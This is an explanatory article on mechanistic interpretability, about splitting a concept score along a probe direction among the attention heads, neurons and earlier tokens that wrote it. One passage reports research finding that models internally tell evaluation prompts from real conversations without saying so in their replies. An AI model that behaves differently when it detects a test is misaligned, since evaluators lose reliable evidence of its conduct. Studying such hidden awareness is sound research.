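# Tracing a linear concept direction back to the components that write it

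## What does it mean for a part of the model to write a concept direction?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. To make a prediction, it computes large arrays of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks work internally, have found that many concepts correspond at least partly to directions in these activations. For example, the activations shift one way along a certain vector when a text is positive in tone and the opposite way when it is negative. Researchers have found similar directions for the truth of a statement and the toxicity of a quotation.

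Finding such a direction does not explain how the signal got there. Some part of the network must produce the shift from the words of the prompt, and a large model has thousands of parts that could do so. Tracing a concept direction to its source means identifying the parts responsible and measuring how much each one contributed. This is easier in a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, because its parts pass information along by adding their outputs to a shared vector.

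### The residual stream and the components that add to it

For every token in the prompt, a transformer maintains one running vector, the residual stream at that position. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and each layer then adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth it is just the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. After L layers,

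x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

where e is the embedding, a₁ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer 1, and m₁ is the output of that layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron). In small models x may have a few hundred entries, in large ones tens of thousands.

A part of the model is said to "read" when it multiplies the current x by a learned matrix, normally after a rescaling step called normalisation. It "writes" when it adds its output vector to x. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons remove earlier output in this way.

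Attention heads move information between positions, and no other part of the model does. A head working at position i gives a weight A_ij to each position j up to and including i, and the weights sum to one. It then multiplies the residual stream at each of those positions by a fixed matrix W and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

head output at i = Σ_j A_ij · W x_j

Here W is the product of two learned matrices, and x_j is the rescaled stream. The attention weights determine which positions the head reads from, and W independently determines what the head copies from them. In the prompt "The film was wonderful. It was", a head at the final "was" might put most of its weight on "wonderful", and its matrix might copy that word's tone but not its spelling. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add, so each head counts as a separate writer.

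An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It uses a nonlinear function to compute its neurons' activations from the residual stream at that position. It typically has four times as many neurons as x has entries. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats attention heads and single neurons as the same sort of unit because both make additive updates to one shared space. "Component" means anything that adds to the stream, whether the embedding, an attention head, a whole MLP layer or one of its neurons.

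Individual neurons are hard to use in explanations because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses sparse features instead. A sparse feature is one unit of a learned dictionary in which only a few units are active at a time. A transcoder is a separately trained network that approximates an MLP layer's output as a sum of sparse features, each with its own output vector.

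### Concept directions and concept scores

Most concept directions come from one of two methods. Both start with prompts that differ in the concept and ideally in nothing else, then record the residual stream for each prompt at a chosen layer and token.

With a linear probe, researchers train a simple classifier on those recordings, usually logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the concept is present as 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))). The learned weight vector w is the concept direction. The constant b moves the decision threshold and has no part in the direction. The other recipe, the difference of means, involves no training at all:

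d = (average of x over prompts with the concept) − (average of x over prompts without it)

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did both for sentiment. They filled a film-review template with positive or negative adjectives and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used only 16 pairs of prompts, with a real user announced in one prompt of each pair and an AI evaluator in the other, and took the mean difference at the last token. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the mean across emotions.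 Many researchers call a direction from either recipe a "probe", though the two recipes need not give the same vector.

With a direction d in hand, the concept score is

s = d·x

the dot product of d with the residual stream at a fixed layer and token position. One multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is large and positive when x lies far to the side that d points to, and negative when it lies on the other side. Which side means what is a convention. Heidari and colleagues subtracted the evaluator prompts from the real-user prompts, so in their work a low score indicates that a prompt looks like a test.

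The score s is calculated for a single prompt, at one token and one layer, whereas a probe's accuracy is measured over a whole dataset. At the next token, s may have a different value, and different components may contribute to it. Layers above the chosen one run later, so they cannot affect s.

Neither recipe guarantees that d represents the concept it is labelled with. A probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, called a control task, in which researchers assign random labels to words and see whether a probe learns those too. Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion could change the scores along their emotion vectors. They reduced the problem by removing from the vectors the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally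 neutral text. Any such fault in a direction carries over to the trace. If a "sentiment" direction partly measures whether a text is a film review, even a perfectly accurate trace will include components that write whether the text is a film review.

### Why explain the score and not the next word

Researchers who trace a model's computation have usually started from an output and asked why the model gave a particular next token a high logit (the raw score that it converts into a probability). In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) call this a token bottleneck. In their example sentence, a harassment report quotes something toxic and the model continues with the bland word "removed". Tracing back from "removed" explains why the model produced that word, but may miss how it represented the toxicity.

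They also tested whether a concept score and the next token depend on different features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Deleting the sparse features found by a trace from the toxicity score but not by a trace from the next token lowered the average toxicity score from about 103 to 41, and the predicted token did not change on any prompt. Deleting the features specific to the next token changed that token every time and moved the toxicity score by less than one point. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where deleting the features specific to the probe changed the predicted token on a quarter of the prompts.

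A model can represent a concept that matters for safety without showing it in its output. Heidari and colleagues could tell test prompts from ordinary conversations using the residual streams of all six models they studied, yet a judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts. The decoding was far from perfect, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, so guessing would give 0.5.

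A concept that doesn't affect the model's answer may still be reflected in its output logits. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It answered YES to every one, although half did not follow. A probe on its activations separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's logits for YES and NO also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. The output therefore carried much of the information, but a constant bias towards YES kept it from changing the answers. In a case like that, a trace from the difference between the two logits would probably have recovered much of the same signal. The argument for tracing s is strongest where the output carries little information about the concept,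 as with the quoted insult.

### Decoding, writing, causing and reading

Suppose a probe finds positive sentiment at the final "was" in "The film was wonderful. It was". This raises four questions that papers often conflate.

- **Where can one decode the concept?** A probe answers this by succeeding at some layers and positions and failing at others.
- **Which components write it?** These are the components whose own outputs have a sizeable dot product with d at that position.
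- **Which components cause the writing?** An MLP at "wonderful" may prepare the information that a head later copies to "was". The MLP adds nothing at "was" itself, yet without it the head would have had nothing to copy.
- **Which components read it later?** These sit in higher layers and respond to the signal along d, perhaps to choose the next word.

Tracing a direction to its source means finding what writes it and what causes that writing. Decoding comes first and supplies the direction d and a place to look. Reading happens downstream, and we learn little about it from successful decoding. A probe measures what information is available in the activations, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it, but not whether the model uses that information.

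The usual way to test whether a model uses a decoded direction is to remove it and see whether behaviour changes. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) applied this test to tiny two-layer models that predict closing brackets. They could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions that carried the depth made almost no difference to accuracy. When they instead stopped the model from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy over long distances fell by 97 percentage points. Other interventions in the same models suggested that the attention mechanism does read the depth signal, so a component can read a signal even when the final answer does not depend on it.

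Larger models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked sparse features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how closely they align with a truth probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Deleting the shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

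Other directions do influence behaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues added their "blissful" vector to the activations for certain activities, the model came to prefer those activities. Adding a vector by hand shows that later components respond to it, though the vector may be added at a strength that never occurs naturally.

We can trace a concept direction's score to the components that produced it, whether or not later components use that score. The trace explains the score, so a claim about the model's answer needs separate evidence.

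### Direct effects, indirect effects and baselines

We can define the remaining terms with a small example. It uses the final "was" again and assumes that only four components have written there: the embedding, two attention heads and one MLP layer that runs after both heads. The entries are invented dot products of d with each component's output, and each column adds up to the concept score.

| Component | "…wonderful. It was" | Same prompt, head A set to zero | "…terrible. It was" |
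|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "was" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Head B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MLP | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| **Concept score s** | **3.5** | **0.8** | **−2.2** |

Setting head A's output to zero is an ablation, which means replacing a component's output with another value to see what changes. Here the score drops by 2.7. Of that drop, 2.0 is head A's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the score without passing through a later component. The other 0.7 is its indirect effect, which occurs because the MLP reads head A's output and adds less to the score without it.

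*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines direct and indirect effects formally. To find a component's direct effect, one changes that component and holds every other component at its original value. To find its indirect effect, one leaves the component's own output alone and gives the later components the values they would have taken under the change. Only components writing at the chosen token position can therefore have a direct effect. Everything computed at "wonderful" influences the score at "was" indirectly, through at least one attention head.

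Direct and indirect effects do not always sum to the total effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which brought these notions to language models, notes that the sum is guaranteed for linear models but requires further assumptions for others. For one component's effect on a concept score s, the sum is exact because s is the sum of what the components wrote. However, the indirect effects of different components may not add up. If two heads feed the same MLP, its nonlinear response to losing both may differ from the sum of its responses to losing each one separately.

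These numbers also depend on a baseline, the reference state from which a contribution is measured. With a baseline of zero, head A contributes 2.0 directly and head B contributes 0.4. The baseline can instead be a counterfactual prompt, which matches the original except in the concept under study. Here that prompt is "The film was terrible. It was". Head B writes 0.4 on both prompts, so it doesn't help explain why the original scores as positive, and its contribution against this baseline is zero. Head A's direct contribution rises to 3.8.

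Ablations likewise differ in what they substitute for the original output. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes resample ablation, which uses the value from a counterfactual example; mean ablation, which uses an average over a set of examples; and optimal ablation, which uses a learned constant. Zero is the simplest substitute and the hardest to justify. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

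In the example, the indirect effect has the same sign as the direct one, but it can also have the opposite sign. Suppose a component writes an amount u along d, and a later component reads this and writes −u. The earlier component's direct effect is u, yet ablating it doesn't change the final score. McGrath and colleagues found partial versions of this in a 7-billion-parameter model, where they measured the logit of the top predicted token. After they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, a later attention layer often contributed more and later MLPs suppressed the token less. Together these changes restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed. They left open whether the same happens along concept directions. Where it does, ablating a component will make it look much less important than its direct effect suggests.

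## How is a concept score divided among the components that wrote it directly?

The residual stream is a sum, and the dot product of d with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products. One needs nothing more to divide a concept score among the components that wrote it. Let c₁ to c_n be the vectors that the components added at the chosen token position, up to the chosen layer. Then

x = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n

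s = d·x = d·c₁ + d·c₂ + … + d·c_n

This split is called direct feature attribution, and each term d·c_i is one component's contribution. The equality is exact, with no interaction terms between components. A contribution is negative when the component's output points away from d, and zero when the output is perpendicular to d, however large it is.

Here is an invented example, with numbers unrelated to those in the earlier table. A model has a sentiment direction d, and we read the score at the last token of "I loved the soup. It was". The negative twin of this prompt replaces "loved" with "hated". Four components have written at that token, and MLP M runs after both heads.

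| Component | Positive prompt | Negative twin |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Head A | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Head B | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| MLP M | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| **Concept score s** | **10.0** | **7.2** |

On the positive prompt, MLP M wrote 4.0 of the total score of 10.0. The negative twin also has a score above zero. This is possible because a probe's constant b sets the boundary between positive and negative texts, which need not be at zero. Here it might be at 8.6.

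The calculation takes one run of the model, storing each component's output, and then one dot product per component. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (2019) has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the list has fewer than 160 entries. In TransformerLens, an open-source library for this kind of work, *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* produces the full list of vectors from a stored run, including an entry for the biases, which are constant vectors that some models add in every layer. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) leaves the biases out because they carry no information about the input. That is reasonable for a ranking, but the remaining contributions no longer add up to s. Checking the total against s is an easy way to find mistakes, such as a missing term or a stream read before a layer's attention output instead of after it.

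### Single heads and single neurons

An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs plus a bias, so each head gets its own term. That term splits further among the earlier words the head attends to, because the head's output is a weighted sum over positions.

MLP layers split into neurons in the same way. Neuron u adds its activation a_u multiplied by a fixed output vector w_u, so its contribution is

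a_u × (d·w_u)

The factor d·w_u depends only on the model's weights and the direction. Its sign determines whether the neuron raises or lowers the score when it fires, and the activation scales that effect on this prompt. In the soup example, a neuron in MLP M with an activation of 2.5 and a d·w_u of 0.4 would contribute 1.0. Another with an activation of 2.0 and a d·w_u of −0.3 would contribute −0.6, and the layer's other neurons would contribute the remaining 3.6.

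Each neuron's contribution to a concept score can be found by computing d·w_u once for every neuron and multiplying it by the neuron's activation. This leaves a single number per neuron and avoids storing every neuron's output vector, which takes so much memory that it works only for small models or short inputs, according to TransformerLens' documentation.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, show why both factors matter. They trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles and found 91 neurons in its last MLP layer that fire when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Going by the output weights alone, such a neuron raises the logits of the nine tokens for its own cell by 3.00 on average and hardly affects the other empty cells. That figure doesn't include how strongly the neuron fires on a given board.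 When they replaced the activation with its average, the correct token's logit fell by 11.4, which fits an activation of several units. This agreement is easier to get in the last layer than in most others, because there are no later layers for the change to affect.

Contributions from individual neurons and attention channels cancel heavily. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the logits of 115 fairly confident next-token predictions among the 46,080 neurons and attention channels of a model built like GPT-2 Small. An attention channel is one entry of a head's internal vector together with the fixed output vector it scales. When these units were ranked by signed contribution, the top 53 typically added up to 90% of the net total, but it took 23,971 to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values. The contributions against the predicted token added up to about 20 times the net total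 in this model, and a median of seven times across 18 models.

Oskin treats the net total as the right denominator, on the view that most of the opposing contributions are routine upkeep of the residual stream, not evidence against the prediction. Whichever denominator is used, a claim that a component "accounts for 30% of the score" means little unless the denominator is stated. In the soup example every entry is positive, so the choice doesn't matter. Where large entries cancel, a single component can contribute more than 100% of the net score. Oskin measured token logits, and the amount of cancellation along a concept direction could be quite different.

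### Freezing the normalisation

If researchers took d from the raw residual stream, the split above needs no changes. Often, though, the direction belongs to a normalised copy of the stream. Heads and MLP layers read such a copy, and so does the final step that turns the stream into logits. The usual operation is LayerNorm:

LN(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + k

Here μ is the mean of the entries of x and σ is their standard deviation. The vectors g and k are learned constants, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

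Most of this is harmless. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each component can have its own mean subtracted. Multiplying by g is linear, and k adds a constant that belongs to no component. Only σ resists splitting, since it depends on all the components together. The standard remedy is to freeze it, using the value of σ from the actual run as if it were a constant:

contribution of c_i = d · (g ⊙ (c_i − μ_i)) / σ

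where μ_i is the mean of the entries of c_i. The contributions still add up exactly to the score on this prompt, once one includes the constant d·k. But they no longer tell us what would happen if a component were missing, because σ would then change too.

Suppose d in the soup example belongs to a normalised stream and σ is 2 on the positive prompt. Before the division by σ, head A's contribution of 3.0 was 6.0 and the total score of 10.0 was 20.0. Removing head A's output while holding MLP M's output fixed leaves 14.0. If σ falls to 1.6 in the smaller stream, the score becomes 14.0/1.6 = 8.75, a drop of 1.25 rather than 3.0. Head B now contributes 2.5 instead of 2.0, although its output hasn't changed.

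In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for token logits in GPT-2 Small. They computed each head's contribution with σ frozen, then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, let σ adjust, and recorded the true change in the correct token's logit. Across 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. This shows that a contribution computed with σ frozen can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component. But the 49% is an average over all heads for one kind of direction, so it isn't a correction factor for concept scores. They also fine-tuned a version of the model in which a constant replaces σ everywhere. The error in that version was zero, but its predictions were slightly worse, with a loss of 3.08 on web text against 3.01 for a copy fine-tuned equally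 long with LayerNorm in place.

A component can act entirely through the LayerNorm scale σ. Some neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 models have large output vectors that push all token logits about equally. Researchers call them confidence neurons because they can enlarge σ, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less certain. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, and the model's predictions got worse. The same replacement had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. When σ is frozen, such a neuron gets a contribution near zero along any direction orthogonal to its output, even if it scales down the whole score.

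The scale σ also differs from prompt to prompt. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) notes that this alone makes a head's measured contribution vary somewhat across prompts. Part of the difference in a component's contribution between a prompt and its negative twin may therefore come from σ rather than from what the component wrote. Computing the contributions on the raw stream as well would separate the two.

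All of this assumes that the model normalises the input to each component but not the running sum itself, as GPT-2 and most later language models do. Chen and colleagues point out that some older designs, such as the original BERT, normalise the running sum after each addition and so need a different decomposition.

### From token logits to concept directions

Direct feature attribution grew out of direct logit attribution, a method for explaining next-token predictions. A model computes a token's logit by taking the dot product of the final normalised stream with a learned vector for that token, called its unembedding vector. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which applies the unembedding vectors to the stream at earlier layers to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. As Chughtai and colleagues explain, direct logit attribution extends this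 by applying the vectors to each component's output separately. It is direct feature attribution with d set to an unembedding vector.

Researchers often use the difference between two unembedding vectors. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to", the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John" gives a direction for measuring how much each component favours the right name over the wrong one. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, including whatever makes the model predict a name rather than another kind of word.

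The direction d need not stand for a token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) applied the same split to sparse features and called it direct feature attribution by analogy. The paper trained dictionaries on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. A feature's input weights divide into one slice per head, and the dot product of each slice with its head's output is that head's contribution. The split is exact for the feature's value before the last step, which sets negative values to zero. If the contributions sum to −0.5, the feature is off, and they explain how far it was from switching on.

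*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) uses the input weights of a single neuron as d. It studies neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models that promote one token, and counts a head as active when the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights is more than two standard deviations above the average. For a neuron in GPT-2 Large that promotes "number", one head was active in phrases about ranking, such as "peaked at number one", and a different head was active in phrases such as "passport number". Different heads can therefore write the same direction in different contexts, and a trace on one prompt may miss most of them.

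Chen and colleagues measured the overall size of a component's dot products with all the input weights of an MLP layer. They also removed the component's output from what all later MLP layers read and recorded how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. The two measures ranked components within the same layer very similarly, with average rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.96 in five Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is decent evidence that such dot products track something the model uses on average over many sentences, but weak evidence about any single prompt.

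Extending this to concept directions is a small step. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) measures a component's contribution by projecting its output onto a direction for refusing a request. *DePass* (2025) likewise uses projections onto a chosen direction, at any layer, as attribution scores. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits the direction as well as the residual stream. It writes a difference of unembedding vectors as a weighted sum of sparse features plus a remainder, so one can see which feature a layer's contribution came through.

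### Components that feed the writers

A contribution is a direct effect, so the table leaves out indirect effects. In the soup example, the table has no row for an MLP layer that computed the tone at "loved", five tokens before the final "was", or for the components that determined which tokens head A attended to.

The table also doesn't show how much of MLP M's 4.0 depends on head A's output. Removing head A could therefore lower the score by far more than 3.0, or by less if later components compensate. Repeating the split at each writer traces the score further back through the model, but each step requires holding more of the model's behaviour fixed.

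Oskin compared the contributions with the effect of actually removing units. Because the split is linear, removing several units should lower the predicted token's logit by the sum of their contributions. In the GPT-2-sized model, removing the top 4, 16 or 64 units lowered it by only 42% to 50% of that sum. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, which compute something different once the others are gone. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same kind of compensation after removing whole attention layers.

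### Components that erase earlier writing

A later component can also remove what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this would free up room, since a model has far more neurons and head outputs than the residual stream has dimensions. According to the blog post *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, they found hints of such removal, including neurons whose output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, so that they respond to a direction by writing its negative.

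Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. To measure how much of a component's output b was still present in a later stream a, they used the projection ratio

(a·b) / (b·b)

which is 1 if b is fully present and 0 if it has gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 90.7% of the first head's output. This was a reaction to the first head and not a coincidence. When Janiak and colleagues hid its output from those six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91.

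They then measured direct logit attribution, using the difference between the logits of the model's two most likely tokens. Across positions in 30 text samples, the first head's contribution had a correlation of −0.70 with the matching part of the erasing heads' contributions. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what the first head appeared to add.

Four prompts built for the study show how this can mislead. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly ranks "bottom" above "top", and direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head a sizeable share of the credit. Yet feeding that head 300 unrelated texts in place of the prompt hardly changed its contribution, so the contribution hardly depended on what the prompt said. Other heads with large contributions lost most of them in the same test, as expected of heads that use the prompt. The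 study covers one head in one small model, so it shows that erasure can distort an attribution but not how often it does.

When later components erase what an earlier one wrote, the entries still sum to s, because the writer and the erasers each have an entry. But a single entry can be misleading when read alone. Suppose the soup example had two more rows: an early head C with 5.0, and a group of later heads with −4.5 that respond to it. Head C would have the largest entry, but removing it would lower the score by only 0.5, because the later heads would have nothing to erase. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking contributions across varied prompts and combining them with activation patching, which replaces a component's output and lets later components respond.

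Erasure matters only if it happens before the layer where the score is read. In the four-layer model, nearly all of the first head's output would still be in the stream after the second layer, but only about an eighth of it after the third. Oskin's measurements suggest that what early layers write generally doesn't last: in the GPT-2-sized model, a vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths. For a probe late in the network, large contributions from the first few layers are therefore the ones to check first.

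## Which earlier words does the signal come from?

Only attention heads move information between positions, so if part of a concept score depends on earlier words, at least one head must have carried it to the token where we read the score. In the soup example, head A wrote 3.0 of the sentiment score at the last token of "I loved the soup. It was". A head's output is a sum of contributions from the tokens it reads from, so we can divide that 3.0 among those tokens.

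A head's matrix W is the product W_O W_V. Here W_V turns the rescaled residual stream at position j into a shorter value vector v_j, and W_O turns value vectors into something the head can add to the stream. If we hold the attention weights A_ij at their values from the actual run and take the dot product with d, we get

head A's contribution at i = Σ_j A_ij × (d·W_O v_j)

Each term belongs to one source token. The first factor is how much the head attends to that token, and the second is how much sentiment the head would write if it attended to nothing else. Here are invented values for head A:

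| Source token | Attention weight | d·W_O v_j | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| "loved" | 0.30 | 7.0 | 2.10 |
| Full stop | 0.10 | 7.0 | 0.70 |
| The other four tokens | 0.05 | 1.8 (average) | 0.09 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **3.00** |

So 2.1 came from "loved", 0.7 from the full stop and 0.2 from everything else. The full stop has no tone of its own, but an earlier head may have copied the tone of "loved" to it. Tigges and colleagues found that commas can hold sentiment this way.

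Several heads in a layer may carry the same signal from the same token. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in *Progress on Attention* by training sparse features to imitate an attention layer. When they let each feature pass through only one head, they typically needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. It therefore makes sense to add up a token's contributions over all the heads in a layer before deciding that the token is unimportant.

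### Why attention weights alone mislead

In the table, "I" receives 55% of the attention but supplies only 4% of head A's contribution. Many researchers have read attention weights directly as a measure of which words matter, which would make "I" the most important token here.

According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the largest attention weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models, even though it carries little information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured value vectors in five open models and found that the first token's vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head.

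Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had found the same pattern in BERT, an early language model. Commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages got large attention weights, but the vectors the heads copied from them were short. They proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖A_ij · W x_j‖, instead of the weight alone.

Length still ignores direction, and two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each token's weighted vector points along the output o_i:

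c_ij = A_ij × (‖W x_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, W x_j)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in c_ij for tokens after the first, and 8% for the first token. The weight multiplied by the cosine explained 83% for the later tokens. Looking only at weights therefore misses much of the variation in c_ij. These figures don't show that c_ij matters to the model, since c_ij is by definition the product of the three factors.

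A removal test gives better evidence. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by several measures in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, deleted the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Ranking by raw attention weight did worst. Including the length of the value vector in the measure helped, and including its direction helped most. The main comparison excluded attention sinks because deleting them damages a model disproportionately.

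This damage suggests that sinks have an effect despite their short value vectors. In both studies, the first token's value vector tended to point slightly against those of other tokens. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank that vector towards zero in Llama-3.1-8B, predictions got steadily worse. A sink's small negative contribution in a trace may therefore be real.

For a concept score, d replaces the head's own output direction. A token can supply most of a head's output and still contribute nothing to the score if what it supplies is perpendicular to d.

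Raw attention weights are sometimes a good guide to which input tokens matter. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of ranking input tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each ranking's score was how well the model predicted the right next token when it saw only the top-ranked tokens, minus how well it did without them. On questions about a passage, average attention weights scored 72.4, close to the 74.8 scored by the paper's own method, which also uses value vectors. On film reviews, attention weights scored 11.5 and the paper's method scored 30.2. Attention weights may work so well on the passage questions because answering them often means copying a phrase from the passage.

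### Splitting a probe's decision by head and by token

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, applied the split to probes trained to identify how two named things in a sentence are related, for instance that one person is the other's child. They gave each model a sentence with both names blanked out, asked it to fill in the blanks, and read its activations just before it wrote the second name. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

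Most probes read the residual stream, where the heads' outputs are already added together. These probes read the heads' outputs separately. Each input x_m is one entry of one head's output vector, and the probe has a weight W_c,m on it for each relation c. To explain why a probe chose relation ĉ, Popovič and Färber compare its weights with a mixture of the weights for the other relations:

ΔW = W_ĉ − Σ_{c≠ĉ} π_c W_c

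The numbers π_c add up to one and are largest for the relations that came closest to winning. The vector ΔW then plays the part of d. Two scores follow from it:

HeadScore(h) = Σ_{m in head h} ΔW_m · x_m

TokenScore(j) = Σ_m ΔW_m · x_m(j)

Here x_m(j) is the part of x_m that the head copied from token j. Both scores split the same total, one by head and the other by source token. But ΔW can weight the same entry differently for different heads, so it is not a direction in the residual stream.

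The probes were tested on FewRel, a collection of sentences labelled with relations. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, guessing would give 20% accuracy. Probes on the separate head outputs reached about 90 to 91% in all four models, and probes on the attention layers' combined outputs reached 75 to 87%. When the probes could use only what the heads had copied from the last token of the first name, accuracy fell to about 65% for separate heads and 60% for combined outputs. The probes must therefore get much of their information about the relation from other words.

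TokenScore can show which earlier words the signal comes from. For a sentence about a bridge over a river, it was high for "crosses", which expresses the relation, but also for "bridge", which merely tends to occur with it. To see whether the probes were mostly matching vocabulary, Popovič and Färber measured how characteristic each word was of the predicted relation in the training examples. This measure's rank correlation with TokenScore was only about 0.1, and between 5% and 8% of the probes' errors fitted a vocabulary shortcut. Results varied greatly between the 16 relations tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". Probes tended to be more precise for relations whose HeadScores were concentrated in few heads.

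Popovič and Färber also compared TokenScore with average attention weights and found that TokenScore more often picked out the words relevant to the relation. They judged this by reading examples, not by a count or an intervention. They warn that both scores explain the probe's decision and not the model's own computation. A high TokenScore for "crosses" means that the heads copied something from that word which the probe used, but the model may have filled in the second name without it.

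### Following the signal back through relays

The full stop in the soup example shows why one step back may not be enough. Head A took 0.7 from it, but the full stop only passed on a signal from elsewhere. To go further, we can use the fact that

d·W x_j = (Wᵀd)·x_j

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. The vector Wᵀd is a new direction at the source token. It shows what the stream there must contain for head A to write sentiment at the final "was". Since that stream is also a sum of component outputs, we can apply direct feature attribution again.

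Suppose the 7.0 at the full stop consists of 0.3 from the embedding, 0.7 from an MLP layer and 6.0 from a head in an earlier layer, and 5.5 of that 6.0 came from "loved". Head A attends to the full stop with a weight of 0.10, so 0.55 of the 0.7 that head A reads from the full stop comes from "loved". Together with the 2.1 that head A read directly, "loved" now accounts for 2.65 of the 3.0. The signal at "loved" may itself come from an earlier word. In "I never loved the soup", an earlier head could have copied the negation from "never" to "loved" before head A read it.

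Kissane and colleagues turned this into a procedure called recursive direct feature attribution. It starts from a sparse feature in an attention layer's output instead of a concept direction:

1. Split the feature's value among the layer's heads at the chosen token.
2. With the attention weights fixed, split it again by source position and pick one, usually the largest.
3. Write the residual stream at that position as a sum of sparse features plus an error term, and calculate how much each contributes.
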